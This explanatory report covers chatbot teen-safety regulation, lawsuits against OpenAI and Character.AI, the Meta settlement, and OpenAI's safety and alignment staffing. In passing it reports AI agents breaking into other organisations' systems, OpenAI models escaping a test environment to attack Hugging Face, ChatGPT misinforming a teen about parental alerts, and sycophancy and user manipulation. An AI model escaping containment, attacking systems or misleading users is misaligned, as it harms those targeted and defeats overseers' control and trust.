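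Whether a ban reduces harm overall depends on how many teenagers stop using such chatbots and how dangerous the alternatives are for the rest. If the risk doubles for those who continue, more than half have to stop for total harm to fall. Because Character.AI's ban applied at a fixed age from a fixed date, researchers could use phone records to compare 17-year-olds with 18-year-olds before and after November 2025. They could see whether the younger group spent less time with chatbots or moved to other apps, including small ones that don't check ages.

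## Regulators, state attorneys general and new laws

Character.AI and Meta set their limits on teenage users voluntarily, so the companies or a new owner could lift them. Since 2025, public authorities have tried to make protections for young users compulsory. They have ordered companies to hand over information, sued them and passed laws on companion chatbots, which people use for ongoing social or emotional relationships. OpenAI had already announced many of the features these laws require, so the laws have changed ChatGPT less than one might expect.

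### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiries

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer protection law in the United States. On 11 September 2025, sixteen days after the Raines sued OpenAI, the FTC announced orders to Alphabet (Google's parent company), Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and X.AI, according to Lennett's *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children* (2025). According to DLA Piper's *AI companion bots* (2025), FTC commissioner Melissa Holyoak had already called for a study of how companion bots affect children's mental health.

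The FTC used its power under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it question companies for a general study without accusing any of them of breaking the law. It asked how the companies made money from users' engagement, how they approved characters, and how they tested for harm before and after release, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb. A company that had never monitored its chatbot's effect on children would have to disclose that in its written reply. The companies had 45 days to respond, PPC Land reported.

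Studies of this kind can take years. The FTC sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024. At that pace, a report on companion chatbots would appear in 2029.

In late September 2026 the FTC confirmed a separate investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies (CBS News, *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*). On 14 October it sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, as Curi (2026) first reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. Each subpoena is more than 50 pages long and seeks documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports*). OpenAI promised to "engage constructively" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue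 AI safety incidents*).

These subpoenas are a more serious threat than the 2025 orders because they are meant to gather evidence for a possible lawsuit. But they were prompted largely by incidents of AI agents breaking into other organisations' computer systems, not by teenagers in distress. The FTC can sue a company for promising a safeguard that doesn't work, whether it is meant to contain an agent or alert a parent, so the marketing documents could matter in both kinds of case.

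### California's SB 243

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 243 on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to anyone who offers a companion chatbot to people in the state. The law defines a companion chatbot as one that can give human-like replies, meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. It exempts customer-service bots, simple voice assistants and video-game characters that can discuss only the game. Character.AI's product clearly qualifies. ChatGPT probably does too, because it can remember users and some of them treat it as a friend or partner, though OpenAI could argue that people use it mainly for work and study.

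If a reasonable person could mistake a company's chatbot for a human, the company must disclose that the chatbot is artificial. That would help someone who thinks they are talking to a human, but not someone who believes the AI is conscious, as Jonathan Gavalas allegedly did.

A company may offer a companion chatbot only if it has and publishes a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. ChatGPT for Teens offered no crisis resource in about one in eight of the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests on suicide and self-harm. Whether such a failure breaks the law depends on whether a court requires a referral every time or accepts a protocol that usually works.

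When the company knows a user is a minor, it must also tell them that they are talking to an AI, and at least every three hours during continuing use it must remind them of this and suggest a break. It must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from showing them sexually explicit images or telling them to engage in sexually explicit conduct. The institute's testers saw no break reminders on teenage accounts. Their sessions are a borderline case, because they lasted only about three hours and covered several chats, but OpenAI would find it hard to defend a much longer session without a reminder.

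The word "knows" weakens these protections, because a company that avoids finding out its users' ages has fewer duties. A second California law, AB 1043, should reduce that problem. From January 2027, it requires operating systems and app stores to send apps a user's age range, and it treats developers who receive that information as knowing the user's age range. A child whose parent entered the correct age when setting up the phone would then count as a known minor from the first message.

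From July 2027, companies must report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will publish the data, how many crisis referrals they made and what protocols they use. Referral counts could mislead readers because they don't show how many people needed a referral. Suppose one company refers 90,000 of its 100,000 users at risk and another refers 200,000 of its million users at risk. The second reports more than twice as many referrals but misses 80 per cent of the people who needed one.

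Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. People can therefore sue without waiting for a regulator to act, as Mills (2026) points out in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*. A thousand dollars means little to a bereaved family, but it may be easier to prove that a company failed to give a required referral than that a whole product was defective. The family would still have to show that the violation caused the injury.

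### Other laws and bills

On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill that would have kept companion chatbots from minors if the chatbots were foreseeably capable of harms such as encouraging self-harm. He said the bill might unintentionally lead to a total ban for minors. His concern was reasonable, because no company can promise that a language model will never produce a harmful reply. But a bill requiring companies to test their chatbots and publish the failure rates could have avoided this problem without relying entirely on protocols.

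| Law or bill | Main provision | Status |
|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law | Crisis protocol; reminders every three hours that the chatbot is not human, for users of any age | In force since November 2025; the attorney general enforces it |
| California SB 243 | Crisis protocol, protections for known minors, annual reports | In force since January 2026; reports start in July 2027 |
| California AB 1043 | Age range sent from the device or app store to apps | Applies from January 2027 |
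| California AB 1064 | Near-ban on companion chatbots for minors | Vetoed in October 2025 |
| Illinois's therapy law | No therapy by AI without a licensed professional | In force since August 2025 |
| GUARD Act, US Senate | Ban on AI companions for minors; age verification for all users | Introduced in October 2025 |

Mills also lists Connecticut's SB 5 among the laws restricting companion platforms. State legislators had introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills by August 2026, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026). In December 2025, President Trump ordered officials to challenge state AI laws and propose a federal law to override them, but said the proposal should not override child-safety laws. That exception gives states a reason to focus on children even where adults face the same danger.

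The European Union has required companies since August 2026 to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. Italy had earlier fined Replika's developer €5 million under European privacy law, partly over inadequate age checks. Since March 2026, Australia's industry codes have required companion chatbots to check users' ages before allowing sexual or self-harm material. China's internet regulator went further in draft rules published in December 2025, which called for a human to take over a conversation when a user explicitly mentions suicide. Users would then not have to rely on a chatbot's unreliable replies, but a service the size of ChatGPT would need a very large staff to do this.

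### The state lawsuits

Kentucky brought the first state action over an AI chatbot when it sued Character.AI in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). On 1 June, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and it also sued Altman personally. British Columbia sued in September. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits in their own courts.

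Seven of the eight attorneys general, all but Arizona's, are Republicans, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). But concern about chatbots is bipartisan. According to the Iowa Attorney General's Office, 42 attorneys general, including those of New York and Illinois, signed a joint letter asking AI companies to protect children. The eight states share lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix found large identical passages in their complaints, so the suits should not count as eight independent investigations.

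#### Claims about deception

The states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public that ChatGPT was safe when the company knew of serious risks. The Florida Attorney General's Office (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" in its *Complaint*. To win on deception under Florida's consumer law, the state must show that a statement or omission was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer to their detriment. It does not have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular suicide, which is the hardest part of the Raines' case.

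OpenAI can point to its warnings that parental controls are "not foolproof" and that safeguards weaken in long conversations. A court would have to decide whether parents who saw a reassuring advertisement were likely to see those warnings too. Specific promises are riskier for OpenAI than general ones. For example, it announced break reminders after 90 minutes of use, but the Youth AI Safety Institute later found that they rarely appeared. Liability for broken promises gives a company reason to test features before announcing them, but also to tell parents less about its safeguards.

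The eight states also cite OpenAI's former nonprofit status and its unfulfilled promise to devote more computing power to safety research as part of what Bernard and Hendrix call a "façade of safety". OpenAI replied that "no system can be perfect" and that ChatGPT has protections many other AI products lack. If that is true, it helps OpenAI defend its design, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT is as safe as OpenAI claimed.

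#### Claims about the product

Much like the Raines, Florida alleges that ChatGPT is defectively designed, that OpenAI failed to warn people about it and that the company was negligent. It says OpenAI could have used a safer design by removing the features that caused harm and listening to its own safety researchers. These product claims seem less suited to a state than to a family, because product law usually compensates an identified person for an injury. Florida claims damage to its "general public" and would have to show how much of that damage ChatGPT caused.

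According to *'OpenAI is hurting kids'* (Stanciuc, 2026), the eight later suits rely on consumer protection law and on public nuisance, a claim that someone has endangered the health or safety of the community. Florida also claims public nuisance. Governments have used this theory against opioid manufacturers with mixed results. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson, ruling that nuisance law did not cover the marketing of a lawful product. Courts in other states do not have to follow that ruling, but OpenAI will probably cite it.

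#### Claims about children's data

The federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires parental consent before an online service collects personal information from a child under 13. It applies when the service is directed at children or its operator actually knows that a user is under 13. Florida alleges that tens of thousands of children under 13 in the state use ChatGPT and that OpenAI collected their data without parental consent. The state brings the claim under its own consumer law, treating the alleged COPPA violation as an unfair practice. Florida disclaims any federal claims in its complaint, which should help keep the case in state court.

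Florida seeks up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. If a court counted one violation for each of 20,000 children, the maximum would be $200 million, though courts often award less. Arkansas has a privacy law that covers teenagers as well as children. According to The Next Web's *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI collects children's data without proper age checks and keeps it too long.

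These claims put OpenAI in a difficult position, because software that identifies children more accurately protects more of them but also makes it harder for the company to deny knowing they are there. OpenAI can avoid this conflict by acting quickly once it learns that a user is a child. Continuing to collect a user's data for a week after they say they are 11 would be harder to justify than never having detected the child.

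#### What the states want from the courts

The states want penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. Arkansas also wants OpenAI to stop testing its most advanced models until outside monitors confirm that its safeguards work. Florida asked a court in September to halt ChatGPT's development while its case continues. These two requests are far broader than the evidence about teenagers requires. If a judge were persuaded that parental alerts fail, the court could order OpenAI to fix and test them without stopping work on models for programming or medicine.

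### The 42-state investigation and the Meta settlement

On 12 June 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of a coalition of 42 states, according to *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026). *States are probing OpenAI’s impact on children and vulnerable users* (ConsumerAffairs) reports that New York and California lead the investigation, which covers user engagement, data practices and the treatment of minors, older people and other vulnerable users. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it would respond "constructively".

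In August 2026, a similar dispute over harm to teenagers on Facebook and Instagram ended when Meta settled with 52 attorneys general of states, territories and the District of Columbia, less than ten days into a trial. Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion but admitted no wrongdoing, according to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026). *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (AEI, 2026) puts the potential total at about $18 billion, including a separate agreement with Texas.

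Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) lists the new protections, most of which must last ten years. They include a two-hour daily limit that teenagers can turn off only with a parent's permission, and a block from midnight to 6 a.m. The company must also distinguish under-13s, teenagers and adults within a year, and meet specified accuracy thresholds. OpenAI has no comparable public standard for its age prediction.

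Time limits would be harder to apply to ChatGPT. Meta's agreement exempts direct messages so that teenagers can stay in touch with friends and family, but ChatGPT consists almost entirely of messages, on subjects ranging from homework to suicide. OpenAI says teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). That average could hide a few very heavy users. If 99 teenagers spent ten minutes a day and one spent four hours, the average would be 12.3 minutes. A two-hour limit would affect only the teenager who spent four hours, which is how much Adam Raine was using ChatGPT. A sudden cut-off during a crisis could be dangerous, so any limit would need an exception that connects the teenager to a person.

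The most useful part of the agreement for chatbots is the independent auditor, who can see Meta's raw data and internal documents and report concerns to a committee of attorneys general. Meta has to plan a correction for any serious weakness the auditor finds, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding. An auditor at OpenAI could check how many crisis conversations included a referral and how long parental alerts took to arrive. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. Publishing a chatbot's failure rates without any conversations would inform parents and protect users' privacy.

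The agreement also gives the states a financial interest in regulating other companies. About $5.3 billion of the payment depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar protections and making matching payments. This could stop teenagers from moving to a less restricted app. But those companies took no part in the negotiations, and Meta's terms may not suit their products.

### Whether regulation produced the features

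If laws had caused OpenAI to build its safeguards, the safeguards would probably have appeared after the laws passed or shortly before they took effect.

| Requirement | Passed | In force | OpenAI's closest measure | Introduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis referrals | New York, May 2025; California, October 2025 | November 2025; January 2026 | Helpline suggestions | By spring 2025 |
| Break reminders for minors | California, October 2025 | January 2026 | Reminders for all users; 90-minute rule for teenagers | August 2025; August 2026 |
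| Repeated reminders that the chatbot is not human | New York, May 2025; California, for minors, October 2025 | November 2025; January 2026 | Break reminder for teenagers that also mentions AI | August 2026 |
| Limits on sexual content for minors | California, October 2025 | January 2026 | Content settings on linked accounts; Under-18 Principles | September 2025; December 2025 |
| Use of age signals from devices | California, October 2025 | January 2027 | Age prediction | January 2026 |
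| Annual count of crisis referrals | California, October 2025 | July 2027 | Community Safety Report, with no particular figures promised | Due in early 2027 |
| Alerts to parents | Not required by SB 243 or New York's law | | Alerts on linked accounts | September 2025 |

OpenAI introduced helpline suggestions, the first break reminders and the first content settings before California passed SB 243. It also built parental alerts, which neither SB 243 nor New York's law requires. The two laws therefore cannot fully explain these features. But legislators introduced SB 243 in January 2025 and New York's law passed that May, so OpenAI may have built some features because it expected to need them.

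The announcements followed political events more closely than the features did. OpenAI announced its work on age prediction on 16 September 2025, five days after the FTC's orders and the same day that Matthew Raine and Megan Garcia testified at a Senate hearing on chatbots. Five days is too short to develop such a system, but OpenAI could choose when to announce it. Character.AI announced its ban on open-ended chat for minors one day after senators introduced the GUARD Act. It had probably decided earlier, though perhaps knowing that such a bill was coming.

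The dates suggest that statutes played a modest role and that the combined threat of lawsuits, hearings and bills played a larger one. The laws matter more for what happens next. A company can weaken a voluntary feature when a competitor gains users, but SB 243 sets a minimum in California. The law also requires an annual count of referrals, which OpenAI had not promised. Internal compliance plans would be better evidence than dates, especially if they showed that OpenAI built some features only after its lawyers had read a bill.

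### Objections to the laws

Ambrose, who writes for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, argues that many chatbot bills copy ineffective social media rules, such as age verification, content restrictions and bans. She prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. Nearly one-fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 used a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025, according to *AI Chatbots and Mental Health*, a brief from the US Government Accountability Office. Some may have no therapist or trusted adult, so a ban could leave them with nobody to ask.

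The figure measures demand for advice, not whether the advice helped. SB 243 also lets minors keep using chatbots and requires a referral to human help. The objection is stronger against the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors. But even a moderate law can reduce the help users get if a company worried about lawsuits trains its chatbot to respond with only a hotline number.

SB 243 requires no identity checks, because its protections for minors apply only to users the company knows are young. The GUARD Act would require every user to verify their age, including adults who use a chatbot to discuss an illness or an abusive partner. Supporters can reply that any rule for children is easy to evade unless companies have reliable information about users' ages. The device age signals required by AB 1043 are a reasonable compromise because they disclose only an age range.

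Rules can also favour large companies. If compliance cost $2 million a year, it would take a tenth of the revenue of a company earning $20 million but be a trivial expense for OpenAI. Different rules in dozens of states would add to small companies' disadvantage. But a small company's chatbot can be just as dangerous to a teenager, and exempting small companies would encourage teenagers to move to the least protected apps. Legislators could require crisis referrals from every company and expensive audits only from those with many users. Publicly funded tests that all companies could use would also reduce costs for small ones.

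### OpenAI's own proposals

OpenAI has tried to influence these rules as well as comply with them. In late 2025 it proposed a California ballot measure on chatbots and children, which would have competed with one from Common Sense Media. In January 2026 the two organisations combined their proposals into a measure calling for age estimation, parental controls, independent safety audits and a ban on advertising aimed at children. OpenAI had already introduced parental controls, and it released age prediction that same month, so those provisions would have required little new work from OpenAI while requiring its competitors to provide the same features. The audits were a larger concession, because they would let outsiders check whether the controls worked.

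Despite its partnership with OpenAI, Common Sense Media gave ChatGPT its worst safety rating for teenagers that October. But OpenAI helps fund Common Sense Media, so the group's involvement in the ballot measure may have made OpenAI's proposal look more independent than it was.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is also a major donor to Leading the Future, a political fund that supports candidates who favour national AI rules over separate state laws. Brockman's donations are personal, but the fund's aim resembles the company's public position. When the eight states sued, OpenAI said it wanted policies "that apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company", according to Levy. Under a single national standard, companies would not have to follow dozens of different laws. Whether it would protect teenagers better depends on whether it kept the strongest state requirements, including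 the right to sue, or weakened them.

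## Who does this work, compared with alignment research

California's SB 243 requires a company to have a protocol for conversations about suicide, but lets the company decide who writes it, who trains the model to follow it and who checks the results. At OpenAI, several teams share this work, and most of the people known to have led it in 2025 have since left. OpenAI has also lost many alignment researchers since 2024. Both kinds of work depend on the same company's money, computers and managers, so one may have grown by taking resources from the other.

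### OpenAI's safety teams

In May 2026, Zico Kolter, the director who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the company had separate teams for safety systems, preparedness, alignment and model policy, and others that focus on investigations. About 200 people worked on safety there, according to the courtroom report *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*.

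Wellbeing work involves several of these teams, as well as people Kolter did not list.

| Group | What it does | Led by |
|---|---|---|
| Model policy | Develops the Model Spec and decides how models should respond to users in distress | Andrea Vallone until the end of 2025, then Johannes Heidecke in the interim |
| Safety systems | Builds guardrails and tests | Heidecke from 2024 to July 2026, then Saachi Jain |
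| Product | Builds parental controls and age prediction | Fidji Simo from August 2025 to July 2026 |
| Investigations | Looks into dangerous or abusive use | Several teams |
| Outside clinicians | Write and rate model answers, and check definitions | OpenAI's staff, whom they advise |
| Alignment | Helps train models to "align with human values" | Mia Glaese |

OpenAI also hired a full-time psychiatrist in March 2025, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Having a Mental Health Crisis*. A "tiny group" reads the most disturbing chats, and the expert council advises the company from outside.

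Simo managed everything at OpenAI except research and computing infrastructure, which Altman kept. *OpenAI’s Fidji Simo says Meta’s team didn’t anticipate risks of AI products* (Paoli, 2025) reports that she told Wired mental health was one of her first initiatives. Wellbeing work therefore involved both sides of the company. Researchers shaped what ChatGPT wrote to a suicidal teenager, while Simo's side introduced the controls that might alert a parent. ChatGPT falsely told a supposed 16-year-old that it would not contact parents, the kind of error that can arise when a model's answers don't match how the alert system around it works.

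### Model policy after Andrea Vallone

Vallone spent three years at OpenAI, where she founded the model policy team and worked on GPT-4, GPT-5 and the company's reasoning models, according to The Decoder. In her last year she led research on how models should respond to users who show signs of emotional dependence or mental illness. The team existed before the lawsuits, so at least some of OpenAI's wellbeing work in 2025 was a new task for existing staff.

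Her plan to leave became public in November 2025, a month after OpenAI published the results of the retraining. OpenAI said her team would report directly to Heidecke while the company looked for a replacement. By January she had joined Anthropic.

Two people familiar with Vallone's exit said OpenAI had given her an "impossible" mission to protect the mental health of users who were becoming attached to ChatGPT, according to *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times. Vallone did not comment. "Impossible" could mean that she had too few people, or that her superiors wanted a chatbot that users would love without becoming attached to it, which more staff would not have solved. OpenAI's October goal of raising daily users by 5 per cent makes the second reading plausible, but the word comes from anonymous sources and Vallone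 may not have used it herself.

Heidecke already had a wide range of duties when he took over her team. He had joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst, and as head of safety systems he worked on alignment, rule-based reward systems, and tests for dangerous capabilities, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. He directly led model policy for at most about six months.

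In July 2026 Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Glaese. WIRED reported that she was already a vice-president of research and the head of alignment, and became vice-president of research and safety. Heidecke told colleagues he was leaving. Jain, who had led safety teams before, replaced him on an interim basis, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*.

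Simo stepped down the same month for health reasons but remained an adviser, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). OpenAI had dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice-president of product policy, in January. In about seven months, the company had lost the senior managers responsible for model policy, product policy, safety systems and the product side of its mental health work. They left for different reasons, and a company can replace its managers without abandoning their projects. ChatGPT for Teens came out on 18 August, weeks after two of the four had gone. OpenAI may have settled the design before they left, so it is unknown whether their absence contributed to the product's faults.

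### The alignment teams since 2023

OpenAI created its Superalignment team in 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. It promised the team 20 per cent of its existing computing resources and aimed to solve the problem within four years, according to Fortune (2024). The promise covered only existing resources, and an AI company's computing power grows quickly. If OpenAI's total had grown tenfold over the four years, the team's promised share would have fallen from 20 per cent to 2 per cent.

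The team did not receive even that, according to leaks that Fortune (2024) described. In May 2024, its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He now leads alignment research at Anthropic, where Vallone reports to him.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated in August 2024 that the company still had only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match humans at most tasks. He told Fortune (2024) that the departures were not coordinated and that people were "individually giving up". In October 2024, OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. Kolter testified that other teams had taken over some of the readiness and Superalignment teams' research.

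In February 2026 the press reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Mission Alignment team and reassigned its seven employees. The team's name is misleading. OpenAI created it to promote the company's mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. TechCrunch, as quoted by Ftrain, says the team communicated this mission to employees and the public, though The Next Web calls it the successor to Superalignment. Closing it may have weakened an internal voice for caution, but OpenAI did not lose seven technical alignment researchers. Joshua Achiam, who had led the team, became "chief futurist" and resigned that July, a few days before the news of Heidecke's exit, according to Gizmodo.

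OpenAI's Preparedness team handles catastrophic-risk testing. NeuronFeed reported that OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026 to lead it. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. OpenAI denied this and told Constantin (*OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026) that its leads for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, "our head of safety".

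In both accounts, different people are in charge of different risks, so the dispute is mainly about whether those people still form a team. Nobody appears to have lost a job. Constantin's concern was that no single team now had a view of all the risks. Wellbeing work had always had this weakness, because it was spread across research, product and investigations. With catastrophic risks, separate leads could each judge their own area acceptable and miss a danger that spans several areas, such as a model that breaks into a laboratory's network to obtain biological data. With wellbeing, the retrained model, the parental alert and the age estimate can each seem adequate to the people who built it, yet the system can still fail to send an alert about a 14-year-old with a false birth date.

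### What outsiders can count

No major AI company, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, publishes the staff numbers, budgets or computing power needed to compare its wellbeing and alignment work. Kolter's figure of 200 is the only recent total for safety staff at any of these four companies, and it became public because a lawyer called him to testify in court.

| Measure | What is public | What it misses |
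|---|---|---|
| Safety staff | About 200 at OpenAI in May 2026 | How many worked on each subject |
| AGI safety staff | About 16 at OpenAI in August 2024 | Anyone Kokotajlo did not know about or count |
| Clinicians | Nearly 300 in OpenAI's network, of whom more than 170 helped with the October 2025 retraining | How many hours they worked |
| Computing power | The 20 per cent pledge of 2023 | How much the alignment researchers received, and any figure for wellbeing |
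| Job advertisements | Descriptions of single posts | Whether anyone was hired, and posts that cover both subjects |
| Research papers | Work the companies choose to publish | Rules, classifiers and product features |
| System cards | Test results on both subjects | The labour behind each result |
| Named leaders | Most of OpenAI's, and a few elsewhere | The size of their teams |

The two staff figures for OpenAI can't be used to measure growth because they count different groups. Kokotajlo's figure of 16 covers people who worked on the dangers of future, highly capable systems. Kolter's figure of 200 also includes people who build guardrails for current products, write the Model Spec and investigate abuse, so the increase could have happened without OpenAI hiring any alignment researchers.

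A company that wanted to publish separate totals for alignment and wellbeing staff would have to decide where to count people whose work belongs to both, such as those working on sycophancy. Suppose 30 employees work only on alignment, 20 only on wellbeing and 25 on sycophancy. If the company counts the 25 as alignment researchers, alignment has more people, 55 to 20, but if it counts them as wellbeing staff, wellbeing has more, 45 to 30. Listing the 25 separately would solve the problem.

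Job advertisements have the same difficulty. When Altman announced in December 2025 that OpenAI was looking for a head of preparedness, he mentioned models' effect on mental health as well as their growing ability to find security flaws. A researcher sorting advertisements would have to decide whether to count this one as catastrophic risk, wellbeing or both. Advertisements also show the work a company wants done, which may not have started if the post is still unfilled.

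Computing power is a poor way to compare wellbeing work with alignment research. An alignment researcher may have to train many versions of a model to test one idea, while a psychiatrist who defines the signs of mania in a conversation needs time and expertise but almost no computing power. OpenAI could use fifty times as much computing power for alignment as for wellbeing and still employ more people on wellbeing.

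Counting papers would make alignment look larger relative to model policy, because alignment researchers often publish, while model policy staff mainly write rules and training guides. OpenAI's joint study with MIT was an exception.

System cards show a clearer change over time. Since the October 2025 retraining, they have regularly covered mental health emergencies and emotional reliance, which they once mentioned only in passing. Page counts would still be a misleading measure of the work on each subject, because a table can present months of wellbeing work in three lines, while a single test of biological knowledge may need a long explanation. One person often worked on the whole document. David Robinson wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).

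Even less is known about staffing at other companies than at OpenAI. Leike leads alignment research at Anthropic, but the company doesn't say how many people work on user wellbeing. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, announced the company's restrictions on teenagers' use of AI characters. Their involvement shows that senior managers backed the plan, but not how many people carried it out.

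Employees may not know who does this work either. In April 2025, the newsletter Obsolete quoted a former OpenAI employee who found safety procedures so "siloed" that they could never tell what the company had promised, whether it had kept the promise or "who was working on it". Most of the wellbeing work began later, and one person's experience may not be typical. If it was typical, a reliable count would have to come from the managers who assign the work.

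### Did wellbeing work take people from alignment?

Judging by the dates, wellbeing work probably did not cause the main losses of alignment staff. OpenAI dissolved Superalignment in May 2024, and by Kokotajlo's count almost half of the company's AGI safety staff had left by that August. OpenAI hired its psychiatrist in March 2025, and the Raines sued the company that August. Leike complained about products when he left, and none of the researchers who left in 2024 is known to have complained that OpenAI had moved people to mental health.

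Wellbeing work more plausibly took up managers' attention. Heidecke was responsible for both subjects, so time spent on the model policy team left him less for tests for dangerous capabilities. The lawsuits, the attorneys general and the press would all have pushed him towards the problem that had already killed people. Alignment researchers worry more about harms from future systems, which families cannot yet sue over. But there is no public record of how Heidecke divided his time, and he may have delegated some of the work.

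The seven people from Mission Alignment went to other teams in 2026, and some of them might have moved to wellbeing work. Even if they did, alignment research would have lost little, because they had mostly been doing other work.

There is better evidence that OpenAI added people. The psychiatrist and the physicians in the network have skills that alignment researchers lack, and few of them would otherwise have studied how to control a superhuman AI. Engineers who build parental settings or connect ChatGPT to an identity-verification company are not obvious substitutes for alignment researchers either. Simo had worked on consumer products at Meta and Instacart, and most of what she oversaw needed product engineers.

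The additions were smaller than they look, however. If each of the 170 clinicians who contributed to the October retraining had worked ten hours, the total would have been 1,700 hours, about what one full-time employee works in a year. Vallone's model policy team also wasn't an addition, since it had helped with GPT-4 and the reasoning models before it turned to users in distress. Any other work it might have done in 2025 had to wait or go to someone else.

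The comparison may also be partly mistaken, because some of the wellbeing work is also alignment research. Sycophancy comes from rewarding the wrong thing in training. Alignment researchers fear the same failure in more capable systems, and they were testing for sycophancy years before the crises of 2025. The methods overlap too, and a developer could follow the steps of the October retraining to make a model honest with its operators.

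Vallone's career fits this view. At OpenAI she led research on mental health responses, which Field calls "that type of safety research" in *An OpenAI safety research lead departed for Anthropic*. At Anthropic she is on the alignment team. A headcount would show her leaving wellbeing work for alignment, though she may be studying much the same questions.

Manipulation also belongs to both fields. OpenAI's staff discussed it as an alignment problem after the Bing episode in 2023. In February 2026 a researcher resigned over OpenAI's plans for advertisements in ChatGPT, citing "a potential for manipulating users", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. A model that manipulated users in the way she feared could be doing what the company intended, so research that makes models obey their developers would not protect users and might make the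 problem worse.

Much of the remaining work does not overlap. Even with better-aligned models, OpenAI would still have to work out whether a user is 15, send alerts to the right parent and give reviewers time to read threats. Reliable hotline referrals would not have stopped the OpenAI models that escaped a test environment in July 2026 and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Parental controls are not research on superhuman AI, and a company's wellbeing work does not prove its commitment to alignment.

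The evidence suggests that OpenAI brought in new people for clinical advice and product features, but trained the model using staff and methods that it also used for alignment. Evidence that wellbeing work took researchers away from alignment is weak. Both seem to have competed for resources with the effort to make ChatGPT grow. Ten current and former employees told the Financial Times that OpenAI had moved resources from experimental research to the language models behind ChatGPT. The shift frustrated long-term researchers, and the newspaper counted Vallone, who led OpenAI's mental health research, among those who left over it.

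Chen rejected that account, saying that long-term, foundational research still received the majority of OpenAI's computing power and investment. That category includes research on making models more capable, so safety's share of it could be very small or substantial. The employees' complaints also have limited relevance to safety, because the people who had trouble getting computing power were mainly those who did not work on language models, while most wellbeing work and much alignment research concern language models.

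Other former staff have described a similar change in priorities. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified in the Musk trial that the company had become more focused on products. Musk's lawyers called her, and Piedmont Exedra counts her among three witnesses who suggested that OpenAI was not properly fulfilling its mission. Under cross-examination, she agreed that developing AGI needed a lot of money. She also conceded that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of xAI, Musk's AI company.

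### Safety inside research

Chen gave two reasons for the merger in July 2026. He wanted safety staff to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. He also wrote in his memo that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them much more often. A team that sees a model only when it is nearly finished has little time to test it, and delaying the launch may be the only effective way to deal with any problems the team finds.

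The April 2025 update to GPT-4o supports his argument, because the people who disliked it encountered it only in the last stage before release. A sycophancy researcher who had seen the new reward signal when engineers first proposed it could have asked for a test then, when a change would have required days of work instead of a public rollback. A merger with research is most likely to help with wellbeing problems that come from training.

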